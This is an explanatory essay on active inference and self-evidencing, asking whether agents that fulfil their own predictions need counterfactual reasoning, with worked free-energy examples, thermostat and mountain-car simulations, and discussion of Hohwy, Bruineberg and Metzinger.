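# Self-evidencing in active inference, and whether agents that make their predictions come true need counterfactual reasoning

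## Self-evidencing, counterfactuals and the question between them

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive and act. It came out of neuroscience and is based on Karl Friston's "free energy principle", and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. According to the theory, an agent has a model of its world that gives high probability to the observations it needs, and perception and action both serve to keep its actual observations close to what the model makes probable. For example, a person's model gives high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so on a cold night the person shivers and finds a blanket, which keeps the observed temperature near that value. Keeping observations close to the model in this way is called self-evidencing, because observations that a model made probable count as evidence for the model.

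Most other theories of choice require the agent to work out what would happen if it took each available action, and then pick the best. This involves counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow from an action, even one the agent never takes. Such claims are hard to make precise when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Some people therefore see active inference as a way around the difficulty, since an agent that simply makes its predictions come true may never have to consider what would have happened otherwise. Others reply that active inference still relies on counterfactuals, either explicitly or in a less visible way. Deciding between these views takes a little mathematics and some care with the phrase "needing counterfactuals", which people use in at least three different senses.

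### Free energy and the two ways to lower it

An agent never observes the state of the world directly. It gets observations, such as a feeling of cold on the skin, and has to infer the hidden states behind them, such as the temperature of the room. Its generative model is a joint probability distribution over all of these. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, start from the simplest version, which covers only observations $o$ and hidden states $s$:

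$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to each state before it observes anything, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of each observation given each state. A fuller model also includes the agent's own actions, and including them causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, $-\log P(o)$. It has nothing to do with feeling startled. An observation that was certain to occur has a surprise of zero, and the less probable the observation, the higher the figure. To compute it exactly, the agent would have to add up $P(o \mid s)P(s)$ over every state the world might be in, and in a realistic model there are far too many. So the agent keeps an approximate belief $Q(s)$ and works with a different quantity, the variational free energy:

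$$F = D_{KL}[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\,] - \log P(o)$$

The first term is a divergence. It measures how far the agent's belief lies from the belief that Bayes' rule would have given it, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprise, which is why people describe it as an upper bound. (It may look as though computing $F$ requires the very $P(o)$ that was out of reach. It doesn't: since $P(s \mid o)P(o) = P(o,s)$, the two terms combine into the average of $\log Q(s) - \log P(o,s)$ under $Q$, and the agent has both of those to hand.)

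Revising $Q$ affects only the divergence. The second term, $\log P(o)$, does not contain $Q$, so with the model held fixed, the agent can improve it only by getting a different observation. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, likewise pairs perception with the divergence and action with $\log P(o)$.

Suppose an agent's model gives probability 0.9 to the room being warm and 0.1 to its being cold, and its skin senses this correctly 80% of the time. If the skin feels cold, the model gave that observation a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35.

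| Stage | Observation | Belief that the room is warm | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skin feels cold, belief not yet revised | cold | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| The agent revises its belief | cold | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| The agent turns on a heater, then revises again | warm | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Perception lowers the agent's free energy by 0.12, to 1.35. Better reasoning cannot lower it further while the agent's skin feels cold. The rest of the reduction comes from the heater, which warms the skin.

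Instead of using the heater, the agent could change its model so that cold rooms have probability 0.9 and warm ones 0.1. It would then expect to feel cold, and its free energy after revising its belief would again be 0.30, the same as with the heater. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists learning, meaning a change to the model's parameters, as another way to lower free energy, alongside perception and action. An agent that is going to act must therefore keep some of its expectations while the evidence contradicts them.

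How firmly the agent holds its belief depends on precision, the inverse variance of a belief or signal. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy introduces precision through ordinary statistics, where a large error means more when the measurements are less noisy. If the agent believes the room is at 21 degrees, with a variance of 1, and a thermometer with a variance of 4 reads 15, the thermometer's precision is 0.25 and the precision-weighted average of belief and reading is 19.8 degrees. If the thermometer's variance is 0.25, its precision is 4 and the average drops to 16.2. If the belief is precise enough, the reading hardly changes it, and the error persists until something changes the temperature of the room.

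### From Hempel's star to Hohwy's agent

The word "self-evidencing" is older than active inference and was first used for something else. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1965) held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts, which shows that it was to be expected. On this view, every good explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts in time. Michael Scriven had already objected with cases like a collapsed bridge. Engineers attribute the collapse to metal fatigue, but their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is the collapse itself, so nobody could have used the explanation to predict it.

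Hempel thought this did not refute his thesis, which concerns only what one could have predicted *if* one had known the facts. He called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only available evidence for one of the explaining facts. His best example is a star with dark lines in its spectrum. Hydrogen, helium and calcium in the star's atmosphere explain the lines, and the lines may be all the evidence anyone has that those elements are there. Hempel denied that this explanation is circular, because it takes the existence of the lines for granted. It would be circular only if someone offered it as proof that the lines exist.

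Hohwy applied the term to the brain. If you see a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there, the burglar explains the footprint and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. A brain that minimises prediction error is in the same position with everything it senses, because the better its model explains the input, the more evidence the input provides for the model. Hohwy then extends the idea to the whole agent, drawing on Friston's remark that minimising surprise amounts to "maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence". Friston adds the condition that we regard the agent as a model of its world. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because the mathematics shows only that surprise is low when $P(o)$ is high. It is a further, philosophical claim that a creature *is* a model, so that evidence for the model is also evidence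 for the creature.

Hempel's astronomer has no influence on the spectrum, but Hohwy's agent can alter its own evidence. In Hohwy's example, someone who suspects a burglar walks to the window to check for footprints, and so only finds what is already there. Suppose the householder instead goes outside and presses a boot into the snow. The print is no evidence of a burglar, but it is excellent evidence for the belief that there will be a footprint under the window. Hohwy himself notes that a belief in burglars cannot rebut the suggestion that hoaxers made the footprint, and in this case the householder did what the hoaxers would have done. "Self-evidencing" covers both looking for evidence and producing it. Producing it makes sense only for beliefs about things in the agent's power, and it is the part that resembles choice.

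Hohwy has since developed the idea in a book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, which MIT Press published on 3 February 2026. In the opening chapter, he sets out his central claim that for a biological agent, to exist is to self-evidence. He means this as an a priori principle, comparable to the principle of least action in physics, so it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. From it he derives accounts of attention, the self, volition and consciousness. He also proposes a theory of rational choice, "inference to the best decision", in which an agent reaches decisions by trial and error within the limits of its own model.

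Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* argues that the principle does not tell us what kind of beings we are. Nave writes from the enactivist tradition, which locates mind in the activity of a living body more than in an inner model. The International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind (2026) paired her book with Hohwy's in a symposium in May. For the question about counterfactuals, the generality of Hohwy's claim matters more. Because the principle applies to every self-organising thing, we cannot tell from it alone how any particular agent arrives at its actions. A creature of pure reflex and a careful planner could both satisfy it. Hohwy leaves the details of particular systems to what he calls process theories, and the disagreement about counterfactuals is about those theories.

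### Preferences as probabilities

The 0.9 in the heater example was both a forecast and a goal. Active inference represents goals as a prior preference, a probability distribution over observations in which the wanted ones have high probability, and has no separate representation for them. In Bellingrath's example, people "expect" their blood glucose to be in the healthy range, meaning that their model makes such readings probable, and they eat accordingly.

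The link to the more familiar notion of utility is exact. Sajid and colleagues obtain the preference distribution by putting utilities $U$ through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log P(o) = U(o) - \text{constant}$$

If a café customer's preference distribution gives coffee 0.8 and tea 0.2, then coffee's utility is higher than tea's by log 4, or about 1.39. Only the difference matters, because adding ten to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities. Surprise under this distribution is negative utility plus a constant, so avoiding surprise is the same as getting what one wants. Sajid and colleagues accept that one can read a reward function as a log preference, and vice versa.

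They do insist on one difference. An agent that maximises utility orders coffee every time. An agent that tries to make its observations *match* the preferred distribution orders tea on one visit in five. The difference comes from the measure of mismatch, which for a predicted distribution $Q(o)$ is

$$D_{KL}[\,Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\,] = \sum_o Q(o)\log Q(o) \;-\; \sum_o Q(o)\log P(o)$$

The last sum is average utility, up to the constant. The sum before it is lowest when the agent spreads out its outcomes. Getting coffee every time scores 0.22, while the four-to-one mixture scores zero.

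*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of a neighbouring field in which agents learn to maximise a numerical reward, says active inference offers a way to choose actions without specifying a reward. This is literally true, but somebody has to supply a preference distribution instead, or the agent has to learn one, as in some of Sajid and colleagues' simulations.

The notation can also be confusing, because $P$ can stand for either what the agent thinks will happen or what it would like to happen. Someone stranded in the cold without a heater expects to be cold but would like to be warm. Careful writers mark the difference. Sajid and colleagues write the preference as $P(o \mid C)$, where $C$ is a desired state of affairs, and *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) uses a separate symbol, $\tilde{p}(o)$. Without such a mark, the notation describes a hungry agent as believing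 that it is about to eat. Defenders of active inference differ on how literally to take that description.

### Why choice seems to need counterfactuals

Free energy as defined so far concerns an observation that the agent already has. Tomorrow's observation has no surprise yet, so an agent cannot minimise that surprise directly, as *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is to score each plan by the observations that the agent predicts would follow it, using a quantity called expected free energy. The glossary of *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) links variational free energy to inference about the present and expected free energy to the selection of action. In Hohwy's 2016 paper, action needs no second quantity. The brain predicts the bodily sensations of a movement, and reflexes bring them about. The literature on active inference therefore contains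 one account of action in which the agent compares alternative plans and another in which it does not.

The standard account of rational choice gives a reason to think that agents need to consider alternatives. The person in the cold room could turn on the heater, put on a coat or stay put. On this account, for each option, they estimate how probable each outcome would be if they took it, multiply each probability by the outcome's utility and add the results. They then choose the option with the highest total. They will take at most one option, so the estimates for the others describe events that never occur, and no observation can check them directly.

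For a chess program this is harmless, because the program is not on the board and the rules determine the position after any legal move, whether or not the program plays it. It is not harmless for an agent that is part of its world, because the agent's brain or processor is one of the physical things that its model is about, and what it does has causes like anything else. To suppose "I put on the coat instead" is to suppose that a physical system produces an output which, as things stand, it is not going to produce. That supposition does not specify what else should change in the imagined world. Perhaps this person would only ever reach for the coat after hearing that the power was about to fail, in which case it is unclear whether the power should fail in the imagined world too. If the agent is a program and a second copy of it runs elsewhere, it is also unclear whether the copy's choice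 changes along with its own.

Self-prediction makes matters worse. A good model of a world that contains the agent will contain forecasts of what the agent does, and the forecasts may be confident. The ordinary way to get from a joint distribution to the prospects of an action $a$ is to divide:

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o,a)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not do $a$, this is zero divided by zero. If it is almost certain, say with $P(a)$ at one in a thousand, the answer is defined but may rest on very unusual cases in which the agent slipped or malfunctioned. A forecast can also influence the act it is about. Someone who is convinced that they will stay in the chair may stay there for that reason. This influence is a minor complication for most theories of choice, but it is how action works in active inference, where the prediction of getting up causes the agent to get up.

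### Three senses of needing counterfactuals

In the weakest sense, an agent needs counterfactuals if it compares several courses of action, of which it will take at most one. A chess program makes millions of such comparisons, while a thermostat makes none. Bellingrath calls the plans that an active inference agent evaluates "counterfactual simulations", which implies no more than this kind of comparison.

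A further question is whether the agent has to know what an action causes, or only what it is correlated with. If people in a building run their heaters only on bitterly cold days, the records will show that people in rooms with running heaters are cold. An agent that learned from those records could compare its options carefully and still conclude that turning on the heater makes people cold. In conditioning, the agent treats its action as evidence about whatever led to it, while in intervention, written do(a), it treats the action as set from outside and so as no evidence about its causes. A thermostat does no causal reasoning, yet it works because the engineer who wired it knew that heaters warm rooms. If an active inference agent seems to manage without causal knowledge, that knowledge may be in its model, in its body or in its designer's head.

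In its most demanding sense, counterfactual reasoning means working out what would follow from an action the agent is already sure it will not take. People do this easily. A man who will never sell his house can estimate its price from what his neighbours got for theirs. But if an agent draws all its expectations from one joint distribution, the probability of any outcome given an excluded action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so its beliefs about that action may be arbitrary. If it wrongly expects the action to turn out badly, it keeps avoiding the action and never discovers the mistake. An extreme version is known in decision theory as the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof can conclude that it should take five dollars when it could take ten.

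In practice, an agent can use counterfactuals in one of these senses but not another. The chess program compares moves but never runs into the problem of the excluded action, because it doesn't predict its own move until it has finished searching. The agent with the heater records also compares its options, but it still gets the causes backwards. So an argument that active inference does without counterfactuals in one of these senses leaves the other two open, and each of the views that follow has to address all three.

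## The view that action fulfils a prediction without comparing alternatives

The earliest version of active inference, which Friston's group developed between about 2009 and 2012, provides the strongest case that an agent can act well without comparing alternatives. On their account, the brain predicts the sensations the body is about to have, and reflexes move the body until those sensations occur. The brain never lists the available movements or works out where each would lead.

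### Movement by reflex

A doctor's tap on the tendon below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle. Receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, where neurons make the same muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The loop resists any change from the muscle's set length.

In active inference, the brain moves a limb by changing the setting of reflex loops. Suppose your arm is hanging straight and your brain predicts the sensations of a bent elbow. Receptors in the arm signal that it is still straight. The difference is a prediction error, and the reflex contracts the biceps until the error is gone. The predictions concern proprioception, the sense of where your limbs are and how they are moving. Friston's group concluded in 2010 that expecting the sensory consequences of a movement is enough to bring it about, so a theory of motor control can replace desired movements with expected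 ones.

In older theories of motor control, the brain uses an inverse model to calculate the muscle commands that would produce a wanted result. The calculation is hard because many combinations of commands put a hand in the same place. *Embodied skillful performance* explains that active inference drops the inverse model and relies on a generative model that predicts the sensory consequences of action. Earlier critics had called inverse models physiologically unrealisable, and computationally intractable without extra constraints.

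By 2012, Friston's group had extended the approach to optimal control, the problem of finding the actions that minimize some total cost. They expressed the costs as the agent's prior beliefs about how one state follows another and where the sequence ends, which turned the problem into one of inference. They also distinguished "agency-free" models, in which the agent makes no inferences about its own control of the world, from "agency-based" models, in which it infers that control as another hidden state. The argument for doing without counterfactuals relies on the agency-free models.

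### A thermostat that expects 20 degrees

The reflex account is easiest to follow in a device with one sensor and one thing to control. Imagine a thermostat that runs a heat pump, which can either warm a room or cool it. The thermostat has a prior expectation of 20 degrees with a variance of 0.25. Its sensor, with a variance of 1, reads 16. The precisions are 4 and 1, so the belief $\mu$ settles at their weighted average:

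$$\mu = \frac{4 \times 20 + 1 \times 16}{4 + 1} = 19.2$$

The belief is now 3.2 degrees above the reading, and action has to reduce the remaining error. If the prior variance were 4, the prior's precision would be only 0.25 and the belief would drop to 16.8 degrees. The error would then be 0.8 degrees, and the heat pump would do little to reduce it.

The free energy shows exactly how much the heat pump does. When both distributions are bell curves, it is, apart from constants,

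$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(o-\mu)^2}{\sigma_o^2} + \frac{(\mu-20)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right]$$

where $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance of the sensor and $\sigma_p^2$ that of the prior. A belief of 19.2 makes $F$ as low as it can be while the reading $o$ is 16. To lower $F$ further, the output of the heat pump, $a$, must change at a rate that depends on how $F$ varies with the reading and on how the reading varies with the output:

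$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial o}{\partial a}\,\frac{(o-\mu)}{\sigma_o^2}$$

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) gives the general form of this rule, for agents with many senses. It points out that action can affect free energy only through what the agent senses.

Suppose each unit of output raises the reading by one degree, so that $\partial o/\partial a$ is 1. The output then initially rises at a rate of 3.2. As the room warms, the reading and the belief both rise until they meet at 20 degrees and the output stops changing. The thermostat never calculates what the temperature would be at some other output. With the weaker prior, the output initially rises at a rate of only 0.8. The room still reaches 20, because the rule keeps adding heat while any error remains, but it does so four times more slowly.

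### The gain, and who knows it

The rule contains $\partial o/\partial a$, which is how much the reading changes per unit of output. Engineers call this a gain. The thermostat cannot measure it. The person who wired the sensor to the heat pump set its value, and could have got it wrong. The table gives the reading in the same room, with the stronger prior, when the built-in gain is correct, when it is twice the true value and when it has the wrong sign. The units of time are arbitrary, and the sensor responds at once.

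| Time | Correct gain | Twice the true gain | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 20.0 | −24.1 |

An error in the size does no harm here, although the room's temperature would overshoot if the sensor were slow. *Active inference and robot control* makes a similar claim about a simulated arm. In theory, the scheme tolerates errors in the model's constants for the arm, because many of those constants don't affect where the movement stops.

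If the sign is wrong, the heat pump cools a room that is already too cold, which increases the error and makes the pump cool harder. By time 2 the sensor reads almost zero, while the belief is still about 16. A more precise prior would make this worse, because it would keep the belief higher and leave more error to drive the heat pump.

So the thermostat works only because something in it matches a fact about what its output causes. Whether that amounts to counterfactual knowledge depends on the sense of the term. A derivative does describe how the reading would change if the output were slightly different, but the thermostat just follows a single slope and never compares one output with another. The problem of the excluded action doesn't arise either, because the thermostat assigns no probabilities to its own outputs and so never has to divide by an output's probability.

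The causal sense is harder to avoid, because the gain must be the effect of the output on the reading, not just their correlation. An engineer who estimated the gain from the records of the building where heaters run only on bitterly cold days would give it a negative sign and get the thermostat in the last column.

Defenders can reply that this knowledge need not be in the agent. The thermostat's engineer had it, and evolution plays the same role for animals. The stretch reflex contracts the muscle whose receptors signalled the stretch, so anatomy ensures that the correction goes in the right direction, and the animal needs no representation of what contraction causes. Evolution did not require anyone to imagine alternatives, because animals with better and worse wiring actually existed, and those with worse wiring left fewer descendants. Learning can work similarly if practice strengthens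 whichever connections happen to reduce the error.

The reply succeeds for reflexes, where the sign of the gain never changes, but it is less convincing where the right sign depends on the circumstances. To send the rear of a car left while reversing, a driver turns the wheel left, but to send an attached trailer left, the driver has to start by turning right. No fixed gain works for both, so something in the driver has to switch the gain according to what turning the wheel will cause. A defender could still deny that the driver *represents* this effect, but the denial is harder to sustain when the gain changes between situations just as it would if the driver knew the effect.

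### The mountain-car result

A thermostat also has an easy task, because moving towards its goal always helps. Friston and colleagues tested their account on a problem where moving directly towards the goal fails. A car in a valley has to park at a spot on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill and use the momentum from rolling down. Researchers in reinforcement learning use this problem as a benchmark. They usually assign each combination of position and velocity a value, based on the values of the states that can follow it, and have the car move towards higher values.

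Friston and colleagues used no values. They first made an artificial version of the valley, with extra forces that varied with the car's position and velocity, and adjusted these forces until they carried the car to the parking spot from anywhere and kept it there. They then put an untrained agent in the car with action switched off. Over sixteen trials, they gave the car random pushes, and the agent observed how the car moved and learned the forces responsible. Finally, they removed the extra forces, switched learning off and switched action on.

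The agent still expected a force to carry it backwards and then up the hill. No such force acted, so the motion it sensed kept falling short of the motion it predicted, and the engine supplied the missing force. The car backed up the left-hand slope, came down and climbed to the parking spot, where the engine kept pushing gently to stop it from sliding back. When the researchers added a shifting wind, the engine cancelled its effect and the car's path hardly changed.

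The gain in this problem is trivial, since pressing forwards always pushes the car forwards. The difficult part is the predicted path, which includes the retreat from the goal. Friston and colleagues write that the agent's model "has no notion of action". It describes a car moved by the landscape, which is false once the extra forces are gone, and the engine removes the discrepancy by moving the car as predicted.

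In another of their simulations, they gave an agent a model in which it moves along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that loops around two centres and never repeats. Its real environment, left alone, would have brought it to rest. They set the expected noise so low, with a standard deviation of 0.00034, that the evidence could hardly change the agent's prediction. The agent's own actions then drove it around the attractor, even when outside forces disturbed it. With action switched off, it wandered near its resting point.

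Precision matters more for the car than for the thermostat. A weak prior only delays the thermostat, but it may keep the car from ever reaching its goal, because the car's pushes may be too weak to overcome the slope. As Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the agent's expectations about its motion, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped resisting gravity. They compared this with the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggested that dopamine might encode precision.

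Although the agent compared no alternatives, the researchers did when they chose the extra forces. They searched through possible settings for the ones that brought the car's long-run behaviour closest to what they wanted. Friston and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they had "done all the hard work" in creating the training environment, and they grant that it may be true. They reply that the desired states were only in their own minds, and that the agent had only to improve its model of what it sensed. They therefore suggest that it may be a category error to describe agents as optimising a policy at all.

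This is a fair description of what the agent contains, and it supports the view that a system can take an intelligent-looking detour without comparing alternatives. But to make the car park somewhere else, someone would have to design another set of forces and retrain the agent. The researchers also gave the agent equations of the correct form, so it only had to learn the numbers in them.

Later versions of the task replaced the training environment in different ways. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent receives a cost function and finds the parking spot almost immediately. *What is value* assumes that the agent has already learned the constraints of its world and has it infer a way up within a single trial. The agent in *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* plans by looking twenty steps ahead.

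### Bruineberg on skilled action

Human beings grow up in something like the training valley, because adults arrange a child's surroundings so that the child repeatedly meets the right way of doing things. Friston has suggested that parents and teachers create the "optimal worlds" from which people learn what to expect, and Jelle Bruineberg builds on this in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*. An agent that learned only the statistics of its actual surroundings would come to expect whatever usually happens, including bad outcomes. Active inference needs optimistic expectations, so Bruineberg compares the agent to an apprentice, whereas others have compared it to a scientist.

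Bruineberg argues against the view of the brain as a scientist with the example of a shower that runs too hot. Every observation supports the hypothesis that the water is scalding. A brain that aimed only for an accurate picture of the world would accept this and stay put, but the bather turns the tap. Bruineberg concludes that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked scientist", committed in advance to the theory that it is alive and well, and that it changes the world whenever the evidence contradicts that theory.

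Bruineberg draws his alternative to the scientist from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A footballer in the middle of a match sees a gap between two defenders as a gap to run through, and runs, without first seeing a set of objects and working out what to do about them. Bruineberg calls an opportunity that stands out in this way a solicitation. Skill and context determine what stands out, so the same gap might not prompt a run while the player's team is defending a corner. In skilled action, he argues, the agent perceives what is relevant rather than calculating it from an inferred picture of the world plus a desire.

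This extends the reflex account to behaviour that is not usually called a reflex, and it fits how skilled people describe what they do. But Bruineberg still holds that an animal which regulates itself by acting must have, "at least implicitly", a model of how its actions change what it senses. Getting out of the hot shower takes an implicit grasp of which movements will cool the skin. The expert footballer, too, perceives how each opening would affect the rest of the play, which is causal knowledge even if the player could never state it.

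Bruineberg's account also doesn't fully explain how one opportunity wins out over another. A player may be drawn both to run into space and to pass to a free teammate, but can't do both at once. Bruineberg regards this selective openness, or responsiveness to some opportunities and not others, as the central problem for a science of skilled action, and he says that active inference does not solve it. Training may make one opportunity stand out so strongly that there is nothing left to compare. Or the opportunities may compete until the strongest wins, and it is debatable whether that competition counts as a comparison.

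### Predicting a movement that has not begun

The reflex account also appears to require a false belief. Before your arm moves, every receptor in it signals that the arm is still. If the brain gave that evidence its full weight, it would conclude that the arm is still, no prediction error would remain, and the arm would never move. To start the movement, the brain has to keep a prediction that the senses contradict. Similarly, in the thermostat example, the belief is 19.2 while the sensor reads 16.

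Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, accepts the consequence and calls the initiation of action "a functionally adequate form of self-deception". On this view, the agent adds something false to its model of itself, which is useful because the body promptly makes it true.

The standard reply is that the brain temporarily lowers the precision of the senses involved. While it treats signals from the arm as noisy, they can't overturn the prediction, and the movement starts. The thermostat with the weak prior shows the same effect. Its belief dropped to 16.8 when it treated the sensor's variance as 1. If it treats the variance as 16 instead, the belief goes back up to 19.2 with the same prior.

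The action rule, however, divides the error by the same variance. The error has grown from 0.8 to 3.2 degrees, but dividing it by 16 reduces the push from 0.8 to 0.2. In a system this simple, lowering sensory precision protects the prediction but weakens the action. The reply therefore works only if the nervous system can discount the signal where it revises the belief and keep it at full strength where it drives the reflex. This is anatomically conceivable, since the stretch reflex runs through the spinal cord without first passing through the brain. But an agent that uses two variances for one signal is no longer minimising a single free energy, so the reply makes the theory less simple.

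Treating the arm's receptors as noisy doesn't remove the falsehood either. They are no noisier than they were a moment earlier, so the brain is now wrong about their reliability. The philosopher Wanja Wiese has similarly argued that if active inference is correct, systematic misrepresentation makes action possible. Whether this counts against the theory depends on how literally one takes the word "belief". A prediction that is just a setting in a control loop is no more false than a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room. But if the prediction is a belief in the ordinary sense, people are briefly wrong about their own bodies every time they move.

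A mistaken belief that one's arm is moving isn't a belief about what would happen if one acted differently, so the objection doesn't show that the agent compares alternatives. Metzinger explains without any such comparison why people feel, when they act, that they could have done something else. On his account, the unconscious causes of an act are hidden from the person, so the act seems to begin without a cause, and the brain accounts for the surprise by representing a self that originated the act and could have done otherwise.

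Metzinger also identifies a kind of action that the reflex account doesn't cover. Mental arithmetic or a deliberate shift of attention may involve no limb movement and no predicted bodily sensation, so a reflex would have nothing to correct. He proposes that in such cases the brain predicts how much knowledge it would gain "under counterfactual outcomes". His extension of the theory to thinking therefore brings back the kind of claim about counterfactuals that the reflex account had avoided.

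In bodily action, the prediction plays the role of an intention, and the theory needs to explain where it comes from. Bruineberg gives the example of someone whose hand is resting on a keyboard and whose brain predicts the feel of a coffee cup. Lowering the precision of the signals from the hand lets reflexes move it to the cup. But the reflexes can't explain why the brain predicted the cup rather than the keys, because they would have fulfilled either prediction.

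## The view that a self-evidencing agent must compare possible plans

In most current work on active inference, an agent whose reflexes fulfil its predictions gets those predictions by comparing plans. It works out what it would probably observe under each plan, scores the plan, and comes to expect that it will follow one with a good score. Its reflexes then make the next predicted observation come true. Supporters of this account accept that the agent uses counterfactuals, at least in the weak sense of comparing alternatives. They think any agent with a choice about its future has to do this.

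### Why present free energy cannot rank plans

Suppose someone gets home hungry and can either cook or walk to a restaurant that may be closed. Their present free energy is the same whichever plan they consider, because the plans differ only in what the person would observe later.

*Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) makes the plan one of the unknowns in the generative model. The agent then has several competing hypotheses about its own behaviour, and it keeps a separate set of expected states for each. The paper calls the future states in these sets counterfactual.

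Past observations do have some influence. If the person is already halfway down the street, the model treats that as evidence that they are following the restaurant plan. But past observations can't distinguish between two plans that both begin now.

### Expected free energy

The score of a plan $\pi$ is its expected free energy, $G(\pi)$, and lower is better. It is the sum of two parts. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts under the plan and the observations it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about what the agent would observe that would remain even if it knew the hidden state. In a noisy nightclub, for instance, you could know exactly what a friend was saying and still not know what you would hear. With $\tilde{P}(o)$ for the prior preference and $H$ for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty,

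$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The same quantity has a second form. Risk contains the average of $\log Q(o \mid \pi)$, which is minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Adding the ambiguity to it gives minus the amount that the agent can expect to learn about the hidden state by making the observation. So

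$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\log \tilde{P}(o)]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{E_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{KL}[\,Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal. The second form explains much of the theory's appeal. A plan can get a low score because it leads to wanted observations or because it would teach the agent something, so the agent needs no separate drive to explore. Once the agent is sure about the state of the world, no plan can teach it more about that state, and its choice depends only on its preferences.

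### An example with three ways to get fed

Take an agent that can always tell whether it is fed or hungry. Ambiguity is then zero, and $G$ is just the risk. The agent's preference distribution gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Plan A would feed it with probability 0.8 and plan B with probability 0.3:

$$G(A) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

$$G(B) = 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$$

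A is clearly better than B. Another plan, C, feeds the agent every time, but its score is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105, which is worse than A's.

| Plan | Chance of being fed | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.643 | 0.611 | 1.033 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

On expected log preference alone, C would come first by a wide margin. A ranks above it for the same reason that the café customer sometimes ordered tea: the agent is trying to match a distribution in which it goes hungry one time in ten, and a 0.8 chance of food is a closer match than certainty. In the second form of $G$, A's advantage comes from information. Under plan A the agent doesn't know beforehand whether it will eat, so it learns something when it finds out, and this counts in A's favour. It is hard to see why a hungry animal should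 give up a fifth of its meals for that information.

A defender can reply that the preference was too weak. If the agent's preferred probability of being fed is above about 0.92, C overtakes A, and at 0.999 C scores 0.001 against A's 0.88. A stronger preference removes the problem here, but whoever sets the preferences has to consider which mixtures of outcomes those preferences would make attractive, as well as which outcomes are better.

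### From scores to expectations

The agent next turns its scores into prior probabilities for the plans. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues use the softmax function again:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The factor $\gamma$, called the precision, sets how strongly a difference in score affects the plans' probabilities. If $\gamma$ is 1 and only A and B are available, A has a probability of 73%, so an agent that samples plans from this distribution follows A about 73% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 4, the probability rises to 98%.

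Most theories would call this a decision. Active inference justifies calling it a prior belief with an argument that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe as a reductio ad absurdum. A self-evidencing agent is assumed to minimise free energy. Suppose its model predicted that it would follow plans with high expected free energy. Because its actions fulfil its predictions, it would carry out those plans and so fail to minimise free energy, contradicting the assumption. The only belief about its own conduct that fits the assumption is that it will follow plans with low expected free energy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) adds that such an agent will appear to have beliefs about itself as an actor, and that these give it a sense of purpose.

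The argument shows at most that the agent should expect its free energy to stay low. It doesn't explain why the probabilities should fall off exponentially, as the formula requires, or why $G$ is the right measure of future free energy.

Once the agent has assigned probabilities to its plans, it averages their predictions of the next observation, giving more weight to the more probable plans. It then takes the action that would bring about the observation closest to that average. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues compare this last step to a motor reflex. Unlike the thermostat's reflex, which followed a single slope, this one has to compare the available actions to find the one with the smallest expected error.

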